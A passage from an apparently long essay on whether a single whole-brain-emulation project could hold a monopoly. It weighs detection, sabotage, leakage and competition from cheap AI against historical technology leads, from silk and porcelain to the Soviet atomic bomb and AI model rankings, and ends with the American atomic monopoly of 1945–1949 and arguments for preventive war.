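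The two suggestions can conflict, because if understanding comes last, emulation arrives suddenly, when processor speed no longer limits anyone. Stockpiled scans would help prevent a monopoly only if several organisations owned them. If one project owned them all, the final breakthrough would immediately give it a large and varied workforce.

The tested copies Shulman describes could keep later discoveries secret, but by the time the first emulation worked, ordinary scientists and technicians would already know most of what a rival needed.

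### Surveillance, seizure and sabotage

Bostrom argues that an emulation project would be hard to hide because it needs heavy equipment and advances through visible steps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion in total. Building the microscopes and processing the tissue would employ 1,500–4,000 people at the peak, about as many as a large factory. Manufacturers now sell only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so their suppliers would notice such a large order.

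A faster project would be even more conspicuous. Finishing the scan in a month would take about 190,000 microscopes, and adding more would not shorten the several weeks of chemical preparation. A project that spread the scan over ten years would need only 1,600 microscopes, which it could perhaps divide among several laboratories that appeared to be doing ordinary neuroscience.

Some steps must be done in sequence. Even if superhuman AI did all the planning and analysis, work on the rules by which neurons change would take 3–12 months by the essay's estimate, because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the method on mice would take another 2–4 months, and the human scan 2–4 more. These stages total 7–20 months, which would give foreign governments some time to find out and respond.

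But the same steps would slow anyone trying to catch up. A rival that began only when it heard of the first success would need its own 7–20 months, even with superhuman AI and a hall full of microscopes ready. If it stole the neuron equations, it could skip the first stage and perhaps finish in 4–8 months. A rival that already had scans might need only a few days to load the equations and start running emulated people. The need for heavy equipment makes surprise less likely, but it also protects the leader from rivals who haven't invested in advance.

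Surveillance would also work worst if emulation arrived suddenly. Satellites and customs records might reveal microscopes, laboratories and data centres, but they could not show whether a brain model behaved like a person. If a country had scanned brains openly for medical research and had large data centres for AI, the last step might only require a small group to write better equations. Outsiders would have known about the equipment for years but might still learn of the breakthrough too late.

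A project's own government would be best placed to intervene. Shulman wrote in 2008 that he very much doubted whether any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it with a private company. Nationalisation would end the company's control, but the monopoly would pass to the government, which would have more ways to use it because it has an army and intelligence services.

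Foreign governments might prefer sabotage. Since 2025, some writers on AI strategy have argued that a state racing for dominance in AI endangers every other state, because it might lose control of its AI or succeed and use the AI against its rivals. They expect rivals to threaten to disrupt such a project, through anything from cyberattacks to attacks on data centres, and hope that the threat will deter anyone from racing.

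Parts of this reasoning apply even more strongly to emulation. A brain being scanned can't be backed up the way an AI developer's work can. If a fire or a contaminated chemical ruined part of it, the project would have to start again with another person's brain. The specially built microscopes would also take longer to replace than ordinary computers. Sabotage at this stage could delay the project by a year or more.

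Sabotage would achieve much less after the first successful emulation, because the owner could store the scan in several countries and restart the emulation wherever it had enough chips. An attacker would have to destroy every copy or indefinitely deny the project access to large data centres. The threat of sabotage is therefore useful only if rivals detect the project before it succeeds and are willing to act on incomplete evidence. An attack on a nuclear power's laboratories could start a war, and a government would be unlikely to risk that unless it expected emulation to be decisive. With 2026 hardware, it would have little reason to expect this, and an AI project would probably look like a more urgent target.

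### Useful fragments of a brain

A project would learn to model many parts of a brain before it could model a whole person. It might have accurate models of single neurons, a working patch of cortex, or software that predicts a synapse's strength from its shape. AI developers could want any of these. Some critics of emulation research think the useful parts would almost certainly leak, so an AI laboratory outside the project would be the first to benefit from a nearly finished emulation.

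Avoiding this by copying a brain without learning how it works looks very difficult in practice. Engineers would have to test their methods on small pieces of tissue and their equations on single cells. They would also have to train software to fill in missing measurements, as in the approach that Schons considers most promising for large brains. Each of these steps produces a partial brain emulation or a tool for making one. Even a project that published nothing would lose some of its staff to other employers, and knowing that a method works is often a valuable hint.

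Training software to fill gaps in the emulation has another disadvantage for the monopolist. Finding a learning rule that works is easier than finding the one a particular person's neurons use. A model with many such substitutes might be intelligent but gradually stop behaving like the person it came from. It would then be closer to an ordinary AI system, with no special reason to expect it to share that person's loyalties, and AI companies have far more experience than the monopolist in making such systems cheaper and more capable.

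According to Eth (2017), Bostrom considered AI that borrows some features of the brain's design more dangerous than either emulation or AI that borrows none. An emulation project that leaked its partial results might therefore both lose its advantage and make the world less safe.

How much AI developers would gain from the project's results is uncertain. They have made rapid progress with little help from recent neuroscience, and a model that behaved like a person for only a minute might offer them nothing new. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. That estimate is for early research, and results from a project close to success could help AI developers much more. Rivals still wouldn't have an emulation, so the sole project would keep its monopoly over copies of real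 people, but it would face stronger competition in selling intelligent labour.

### The value of a monopoly when AI is cheap

Competition from AI may well arrive before emulation does. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, finds that emulations, if they are ever created, will probably come in the distant future, after AI with general human abilities, or both. One respondent cited the European Union's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) as work that fell short of its ambitions. The experts also thought that AI could speed up emulation research. Schons once assumed that emulations would be valuable mainly for their labour, but he is now less sure because AI is advancing so fast.

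A monopoly is worth only as much as its product's advantage over the best substitute. Suppose an hour of expert work costs *w* from a person and *a* from an equally good AI system, and an emulation costs *c* an hour to run. A sole project can earn at most min(*w*, *a*) − *c* an hour, because customers won't pay more than the price of the cheaper alternative. If a human expert charges $200 an hour and an emulation costs $20 an hour to run, the project can earn up to $180 an hour. If an AI system then offers the same work for $1 an hour, the project loses at least $19 on every hour it sells, even though it still has the only emulation.

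Actual costs would be much higher on present hardware. At the essay's central estimate, running an emulation costs about $40,000 an hour. If it runs at five times human speed, that is $8,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Current AI models can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, whereas an emulation would take several hours and cost roughly a million times as much.

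Better computers would narrow the gap between emulations and human workers, but AI would benefit from them too. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect a human brain to be an efficient design for office work or research, since it evolved within the limits of living cells and devotes much of its activity to things a programmer doesn't need. A project could train a smaller network to imitate an emulation, which might greatly reduce the computing power needed. The essay's guess is that this would work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it expresses much less confidence about months or years, over which memories and beliefs change. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, likened hoping to keep up with AI through emulation to helping horses compete with cars.

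Some uses would remain. Schons thinks accurate brain models could show scientists how nature solves computational problems and let them try some experiments, including in mental health research, on a computer first. This research could bring a sole project income and prestige, but would give it little power over anyone.

The best reply to the argument from cheap AI is that even if AI did nearly all the work, somebody trustworthy would still have to direct it and check the results. A project might want emulated people for that job alone, and it would not need many. The 55 copies that might fit in Colossus 2 could not replace an economy's workers, but they could supervise machines that did. Cheap AI labour would then make each reliable supervisor more valuable.

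The essay gives reasons to doubt this too. Developers can inspect an AI model's inner workings more easily than a brain's, and by then they would have put far more effort into testing it and training it to be trustworthy. Living people with AI assistants could also do the supervising at a small fraction of the cost. But a ruler who feared betrayal by living supervisors might still pay $40,000 an hour for each of a few dozen copies chosen by Shulman's loyalty tests, even if no company would hire one.

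## How long technological leads have lasted

The estimate that a rival would need 7–20 months to repeat a first emulation depends on guesses about microscopes and cultured neurons. Past technological races provide a rough independent check. The best-known races of the Cold War produced leads of three weeks to five years.

### Six Cold War technologies

Bostrom collected these cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies: the fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms; the fusion bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light ones; satellite launch; human spaceflight; the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM); and the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target.

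Bostrom gives the gaps as 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, and calls them very approximate. He dates events only by year, so the table shows the events that best fit his figures, followed by another reasonable way to count the gaps.

| Technology | Bostrom's gap | Events that fit it | Another way to count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months, US ahead | first tests, July 1945 and August 1949 | first working reactors, December 1942 and December 1946 | 48 months |
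| Fusion bomb | 36 months, US ahead | tests of November 1952 and November 1955 | first Soviet test with any fusion, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months, USSR ahead | first satellites, October 1957 and January 1958 | none | 4 months |
| Human launch | 1 month, USSR ahead | first people in space, April and May 1961 | first people in orbit, April 1961 and February 1962 | 10 months |
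| ICBM | 4 months, US ahead | entry into service, September 1959 and January 1960 | first full-range test flights, August 1957 and November 1958 | 15 months, USSR ahead |
| MIRV | 60 months, US ahead | deployment, 1970 and 1975 | first test flights, August 1968 and August 1973 | 60 months |

The length of the fusion bomb lead depends on which tests are compared, unlike the leads for the fission bomb and the MIRV. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's history staff as saying that the Soviet test of August 1953 came "a scant nine months" after the American one. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet device got most of its power from fission, and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Bostrom's table lists 1953, but his 36 months fits only the 1955 test. The American device of 1952 was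 far too big for any bomber, so it was not a usable weapon. In 1954 the United States tested fusion bombs that an aircraft could carry, which would put the lead in usable weapons of this type at a little under two years.

The one-month gap in human spaceflight depends on counting Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which never reached orbit. For the ICBM, the choice of milestone changes even which country led. The Soviet Union flew one over its full range 15 months before the United States did, but put its missiles into service later.

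The median of Bostrom's six gaps is 20 months, and the median of the alternatives is about 12. Both sets fit his conclusion that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. He infers that if a takeoff lasted days or weeks, two projects would hardly ever go through it at the same time. He also doubts that lags can shrink to nothing, because a follower that chose a worse method may need many months to switch, even if it watches the leader closely.

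These figures measure only how soon one determined rival caught up. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19. China became the third country to launch a person in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union and the United States. A sole emulation project could likewise lose its monopoly in a year or two, and the two leading projects could then stay ahead of everyone else for decades.

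### Silk and porcelain

Some much older leads lasted for centuries. According to Bostrom, China was the only producer of silk for more than two thousand years. Production may have begun around 3000 BC. Revealing the technique or taking silkworms abroad was punishable by death. The Romans paid high prices for silk cloth but never learned to make it. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. Bostrom dates the start of Byzantine production to 522, though historians usually put it at about 552, under the emperor Justinian.

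Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and perhaps by 200, but Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century, at least 1,100 years later. China's lead over the next country to make porcelain was shorter, since Korean and Japanese potters learned to make it well before Europeans did.

In both cases foreigners could buy the product without seeing how anyone made it. Europeans knew for centuries that porcelain was possible, but they didn't know which clay to use or how hot to fire it. So proof that something can be done may do little to help a rival that lacks the underlying science.

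Bostrom thinks leads have become shorter because knowledge now spreads faster. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread around the world, industry hundreds, and information technology only decades. The way the silk monopoly ended is still relevant to emulation. The Japanese expedition needed both the eggs, which could multiply, and people who knew what to do with them. A stolen emulation of a skilled engineer would supply both.

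### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Ord uses their different results to work out which steps were hard.

Discovering fission was very hard. Physicists had been splitting uranium atoms without realising it for four years before Otto Hahn identified what was happening in December 1938. It was then easy to think of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. Three physicists or teams independently saw this possibility within about a week of the news of fission coming out.

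There were then two ways to get the explosive material. One was to extract uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. This took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, but the bomb was fairly simple, because it only had to fire one piece of uranium into another. The other was to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically. Plutonium was much cheaper to produce, but the bomb needed implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of metal from every side at once. Ord thinks the United States probably couldn't have finished this design in time without three particular experts.

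Ord divides effort into "insight", which means breakthroughs by talented people, and "grind", which means steady progress that a government can buy with money and labour. Scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while construction took about two thirds.

Soviet physicists had many of the insights independently. Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. Soviet scientists worked out that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, which the Americans missed for two years until the British pointed it out. They also correctly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, which is important in a reactor, whereas the British and Germans got it wrong.

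Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which uranium and graphite were evenly mixed, and concluded in 1940 that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. Because of this oversight, they thought they couldn't build a reactor until they could separate uranium isotopes. They also hadn't thought of using plutonium. The German invasion of 1941 then made the programme a much lower priority, and in 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists.

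Spies' reports corrected both errors in March 1943 by revealing that American and British reactors would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. Once Soviet physicists knew this, they were skilled enough to work out the right arrangement almost immediately, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. An American journal article on a related element had made part of the plutonium secret public in 1940, but the Soviet programme noticed it only after the spies' reports.

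More detailed reports followed in September and October 1945, when David Greenglass, a machinist, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, passed on details of the implosion bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material came to 10,000 typed pages in all. The American government also published useful information in its official history, the Smyth Report, which appeared three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The first edition included a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Censors removed that sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and noticed the omission.

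Ord considers the fact that a bomb could be built one of the most important secrets. A bomb programme is worth starting only if the bomb's value multiplied by its chance of working is greater than the programme's cost. A government that thinks the chance is one in ten will invest only if the bomb is worth more than ten times its cost. Hiroshima showed everybody that a bomb would work, so it only had to be worth more than its cost. The Soviet leadership expanded its programme in 1942, when spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

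Uranium was harder for the Soviet Union to get than information. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the country had about two. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled around 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet army seized uranium in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, said this brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Soviet miners also dug low-grade ore, some of it only 1–2 per cent uranium. Ord thinks nobody could have controlled the supply for long, because low-grade ore is so common.

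Stalin signed the order for a full-scale atomic bomb programme on 20 August 1945. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Soviet scientists had expected to take two and a half years, but trouble with the plutonium reactor delayed them by 18 months. The bomb they exploded on 29 August 1949 was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. If the reactor had worked on schedule, the American atomic monopoly would have lasted about 31 months.

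The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb that it knew would work, and it had detailed descriptions for nearly all of that time. The United States, without such help, had taken 34 months from its full commitment in September 1942. The Soviet programme had less uranium and an economy damaged by war, and stolen documents could not replace the missing ore or factories.

By most estimates, spying saved one to two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six. Stolen neuron equations might similarly save time for an emulation project's rival, but the rival would still need its own microscopes and data centres.

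### What the Americans expected

American officials disagreed about how long the atomic monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reportedly thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. He chaired the Anglo-American trust that bought up foreign uranium, and probably overestimated what it could achieve. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, suggested in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, which was about right.

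The CIA's forecasts lay between these, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how they changed.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | CIA | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
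| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one about ten months before that date. The last forecast before the test, made five days earlier, gave 1953. The National Security Archive has found that analysts repeated the 1953 date in another paper after the test, three days before President Truman announced it on 23 September 1949.

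Analysts' main error was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and didn't know that miners were already working deposits in the Urals. They also assumed that Western export controls were holding the programme back.

Analysts had evidence against this. From December 1946, a chemical engineer in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that a plant at Bitterfeld was making very pure calcium, which can be used to make uranium metal. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3–5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed that some of it went to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated from the quantity of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to fill a graphite reactor. They decided the country didn't have that much ore,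 and kept the lower figure.

Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly nuclear scientists and engineers, may have trusted hard data such as geological surveys more than reports from agents. They also based their timetable on the American project, without allowing for espionage, captured German scientists, published information or the knowledge that a bomb would work. As late as 1950, the CIA didn't believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union. Its analysts were also busy with Berlin and Italy, and none of the roughly 80 estimates they wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

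A sole emulation project could easily repeat these mistakes. Its staff would know how difficult their own route had been and might expect a rival to take as long. Their estimate would probably be least accurate if they thought they controlled an essential supply, such as microscopes or chips.

### Leads among AI models

An emulation would be software once the scan was finished, so AI models may be a better guide than bombs to how quickly a rival can catch up when it already has the hardware. Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top position, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

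Epoch AI tracks the leading model, not the leading company, and a company often overtakes itself, so the lead has passed between companies fewer than the 17 times described in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. For example, o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI's scores put OpenAI first again from December 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026, through several releases. By then its lead over Anthropic's best model was 0.3 points, far too small to be statistically meaningful.

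Counting by company therefore gives some leads of about six months, much longer than seven weeks. These figures measure how long it took a rival to do better than the leader, so they may overstate leads in the sense used here, which end when a rival draws level. But Epoch AI counts any improvement, however small, as a change at the top, which makes some leads look shorter than they were.

Epoch AI has also measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models. The average gap between January and May 2026 was four months, or six if the open model must score higher rather than just not be significantly worse. From 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

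The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that period was American. China kept matching earlier American models, but by then the United States had better ones. An emulation project could lose its monopoly in the same way and still have better or cheaper emulations than its rivals for years.

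### Why some leads lasted longer

Cold War leads were shortest when both sides were already well advanced. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building large rockets before the first satellite flew, so the side that came second needed only months to finish. The Soviet Union took longer to match the atomic bomb because it began most of its construction after the American bomb was complete. The length of an emulation project's lead would likewise depend on whether its rivals had already scanned brains.

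How long a lead lasted depended on rivals' motives as well as their abilities. Soviet leaders wanted an atomic bomb urgently, whereas most countries have never tried to launch a person into space. A project whose emulations seemed threatening would probably face a determined rival sooner than one that used them for medical research. A public demonstration can also motivate rivals by showing them that the technology works and that they need it. The United States revealed this by bombing Hiroshima, but an emulation project might be able to use its workers for some time without revealing that they were emulations.

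Six cases are a weak basis for prediction. If the race to emulation came from the same population as Bostrom's six, its lead would have a one in seven chance of being longer than any of theirs, which means more than five years, and the same chance of being shorter than all of them. The evidence also comes almost entirely from two superpowers with large budgets, excellent scientists and strong reasons to keep up with each other. A small company facing a much richer one might take far longer to catch up, or might never catch up.

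Bostrom's list also includes only races that a second country finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done it since, so that lead is already more than ten times as long as the atomic monopoly. Secret leads are missing too unless somebody later reveals them, as Britain did with its early work on public-key cryptography. Both omissions make leads look shorter than they are. But people rarely remember it as a race when several countries get a technology at almost the same time, and leaving those cases out makes leads look longer.

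## How the United States used its atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For about half of its atomic monopoly, the United States had very few bombs and little ability to deliver them. Its ability to exploit the monopoly grew sharply between 1945 and 1949, so its reasons for holding back may differ from year to year.

### Bombs, aircraft and crews

Few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. He complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

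Historians had to guess the size of the early U.S. stockpile for decades because the government released its figures only in 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, put the 1950 total at 700 weapons, more than twice the official 299. The table compares figures from the Department of Energy (1993) with a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

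| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total power in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series are probably counts of the same bombs at different times of year. Norris and colleagues also give 13 for the end of June 1947, and every number in Gartner's column falls between one official figure and the next, as December counts would. If so, the United States had a little under 200 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

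The American bombs were sets of parts that had to be assembled before a bomber could carry them. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb from the Army, told President Truman that it probably had parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. Someone present remembered that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and they lacked trained teams to assemble the few they had. Technical trouble had also threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium for the cores and the polonium that starts the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its strength every 138 days, so even finished bombs needed fresh supplies.

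The Mark III bomb, a version of the one dropped on Nagasaki, was awkward to use. It was too heavy and had a weak tail. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who pieced together much of this history from declassified files, writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The ground crew then had to put it in a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it into the bomb bay.

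Production improved quickly from 1948. That spring, tests in the Pacific proved a new core design that gave 75 per cent more power from the same amount of material. Engineers were also mixing scarce plutonium with cheaper uranium. In March 1949 the United States began making the Mark IV, its first mass-produced atomic bomb.

Aircraft were just as scarce. Late in 1944, the air force received a batch of 17 B-29 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, according to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*. Four years later it still had only about 30 in service, by Rosenberg's count, all in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico. They could not reach most Soviet cities from the United States and return, so they would have had to fly from bases in places such as Britain, Egypt or Okinawa.

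Demobilisation had ruined the support units. Within a year of the ceasefire, the number of qualified aircraft mechanics fell from 350,000 to 30,000, and only 18 per cent of aircraft were ready to fly. Training was no better in January 1949, when General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. Many bombs would have missed by a mile or two.

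### War plans and the Harmon report

Condit (1996) recounts in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had not prepared a strategic plan by the summer of 1947. The first joint emergency war plan, HALFMOON, followed in 1948. Its air annex called for dropping 50 atomic bombs, the whole stockpile, on 20 Soviet cities. Rosenberg reports that Truman responded by asking for an alternative plan that used no atomic bombs. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, stopped work on the alternative that July, during the Berlin crisis.

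The next plan, TROJAN, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities in about 30 days. The United States had fewer bombs than that at the end of 1948, but more by the following summer. The planners had little choice but to rely on bombing because Truman and Congress kept military budgets low. Condit describes a strategy that accepted the initial loss of Western Europe and eastern Asia in a general war.

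In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what such an attack would achieve. Six officers, two from each service, studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. They answered it in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949).

Harmon and colleagues were instructed to assume that every bomb reached its target area, since the Joint Chiefs were studying the bombers' chances separately. They also assumed a circular error of 3,000 feet, a figure preserved in an uncensored copy of their report, so half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point. LeMay's crews had been far less accurate over Dayton, an American city with no defences.

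The officers had hoped to work out the damage factory by factory, but they lacked up-to-date information on too many Soviet plants, so they used two cruder methods. For seven industries they knew more about, they calculated how much capacity was close enough to a planned explosion to be damaged. They also estimated how much of the country's urban area the bombs would damage, assuming that industry is concentrated where people live.

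| Industry | Capacity likely to suffer severe damage |
|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | 70–95% |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | negligible |

The urban-area method implied the loss of 20–30 per cent of industry as a whole. The officers combined the estimates from the two methods, settled on 30–40 per cent, and warned that the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million. If only half the bombs arrived, the officers expected about half the damage and deaths.

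They concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. They thought most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and fight harder. The bombing also would not prevent the Soviet army's first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East, because supplies already in the field would last for a while. Fuel shortages would then increasingly slow the army and ground many of its aircraft.

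The estimate of Soviet endurance seems reasonable. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times the highest estimate of deaths in the planned atomic attack, and had kept fighting after Germany overran much of its industry. In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings, but described those on psychological effects as informed opinions on a question that nobody could answer firmly.

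Even so, the committee did not recommend giving up the bomb. Its members considered it the only way to do rapid, serious damage to the Soviet war economy, and thought using it early would save many Allied lives, though armies would still have to win the war. They also expected the Soviet Union to retaliate with every weapon it had.

The report's finding about Soviet atomic plants mattered more for any attempt to preserve the monopoly. The planners had reserved some bombs for these plants, but Harmon and colleagues found that too little was confirmed about their locations to assign any. There was also no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would destroy many of the plants by chance. In the last months of the monopoly, the United States could have devastated Soviet cities without being able to stop the Soviet bomb programme.

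### Trying to use the bomb in diplomacy

Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, noted in his diary that Byrnes wanted to have the bomb in his pocket at the London conference of foreign ministers that September. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the subject there by jokingly asking whether Byrnes was carrying an atomic bomb. Byrnes joked back that southerners carried their artillery in their pockets, but he made no threat at the conference.

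The conference ended without an agreement. Byrnes wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria before the United States would sign peace treaties with them, and Molotov refused to give way. If anything, the bomb seems to have made the Soviet side more stubborn, because any concession would have looked like fear. In Moscow that December, Byrnes got more by bargaining than he had by relying on the bomb's presence. He accepted minor changes to both governments and won Soviet support for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

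The claim that Truman issued an atomic ultimatum concerns events of the following spring. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and stayed past the agreed withdrawal deadline of 2 March 1946. Truman said at a press conference in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but the White House explained the same day that he hadn't meant the word in its technical sense. Senator Henry Jackson later said Truman had told him about summoning the Soviet ambassador and threatening to drop the bomb unless the troops left within 48 hours.

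The State Department's historians found no ultimatum in its own or the Defense Department's files, and several senior officials from 1946 could not confirm that one was sent. The records do contain firm but ordinary notes of protest. Iran also complained to the United Nations Security Council, and its prime minister offered the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later rejected. Soviet troops left by early May. The promise of oil and the bad publicity are enough to explain the withdrawal, and the story of an ultimatum was probably exaggerated as people retold it.

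The United States used its monopoly most visibly in 1948. In late June, the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain began to supply the city by air, and in July Truman sent two groups of B-29s, about 60 aircraft, to Britain. Newspapers described them as the type of aircraft that had dropped the atomic bombs, but these B-29s had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the United States sent none to Britain.

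Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949. By then the airlift was bringing in enough supplies to sustain the city, and a Western embargo was hurting the Soviet zone of Germany. The bombers did not force him to reopen the roads. They may have discouraged him from attacking the transport aircraft, but he had other reasons to avoid a war, so nobody can tell how much difference the bombers made. One lasting result of the deployment was that American bombers kept their bases in Britain after the crisis.

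This record fits a broader finding in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. They compare about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to get an opponent to give something up or reverse course. States with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for seizing territory, and that using them would do so much damage to the attacker's reputation and alliances that opponents doubt the threat. The monopoly years are hard for sceptics of this view to explain, because the Soviet Union gave up very little even though it could not retaliate in kind.

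### Arguments for a preventive war

Some people thought the United States should fight, or at least threaten to, while it alone had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most public case. From 1945 he argued that atomic wars would continue until a world government had sole control of the weapons. He wanted the United States and its allies to form a confederation, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give in.

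Russell set out the alternatives in a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948. The West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and would win fairly quickly. It could fight afterwards, and might win after terrible slaughter. Otherwise it would have to submit. In a letter that May, he had predicted that in an early war the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and send most educated people there to labour camps, but wrote that war would still be worth it. He later denied having supported preventive war, but in 1959 conceded that he had favoured threatening war, and that one can't do so without being prepared to fight.

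The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser to the American weapons programme, believed that war with the Soviet Union was almost certain, so waiting would only let the enemy grow stronger. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying that if someone proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Dialogue Review counts him with Russell among the advocates of a first strike during the monopoly, but the remark is usually dated to about 1950, after the monopoly had ended. He never published the argument in full.

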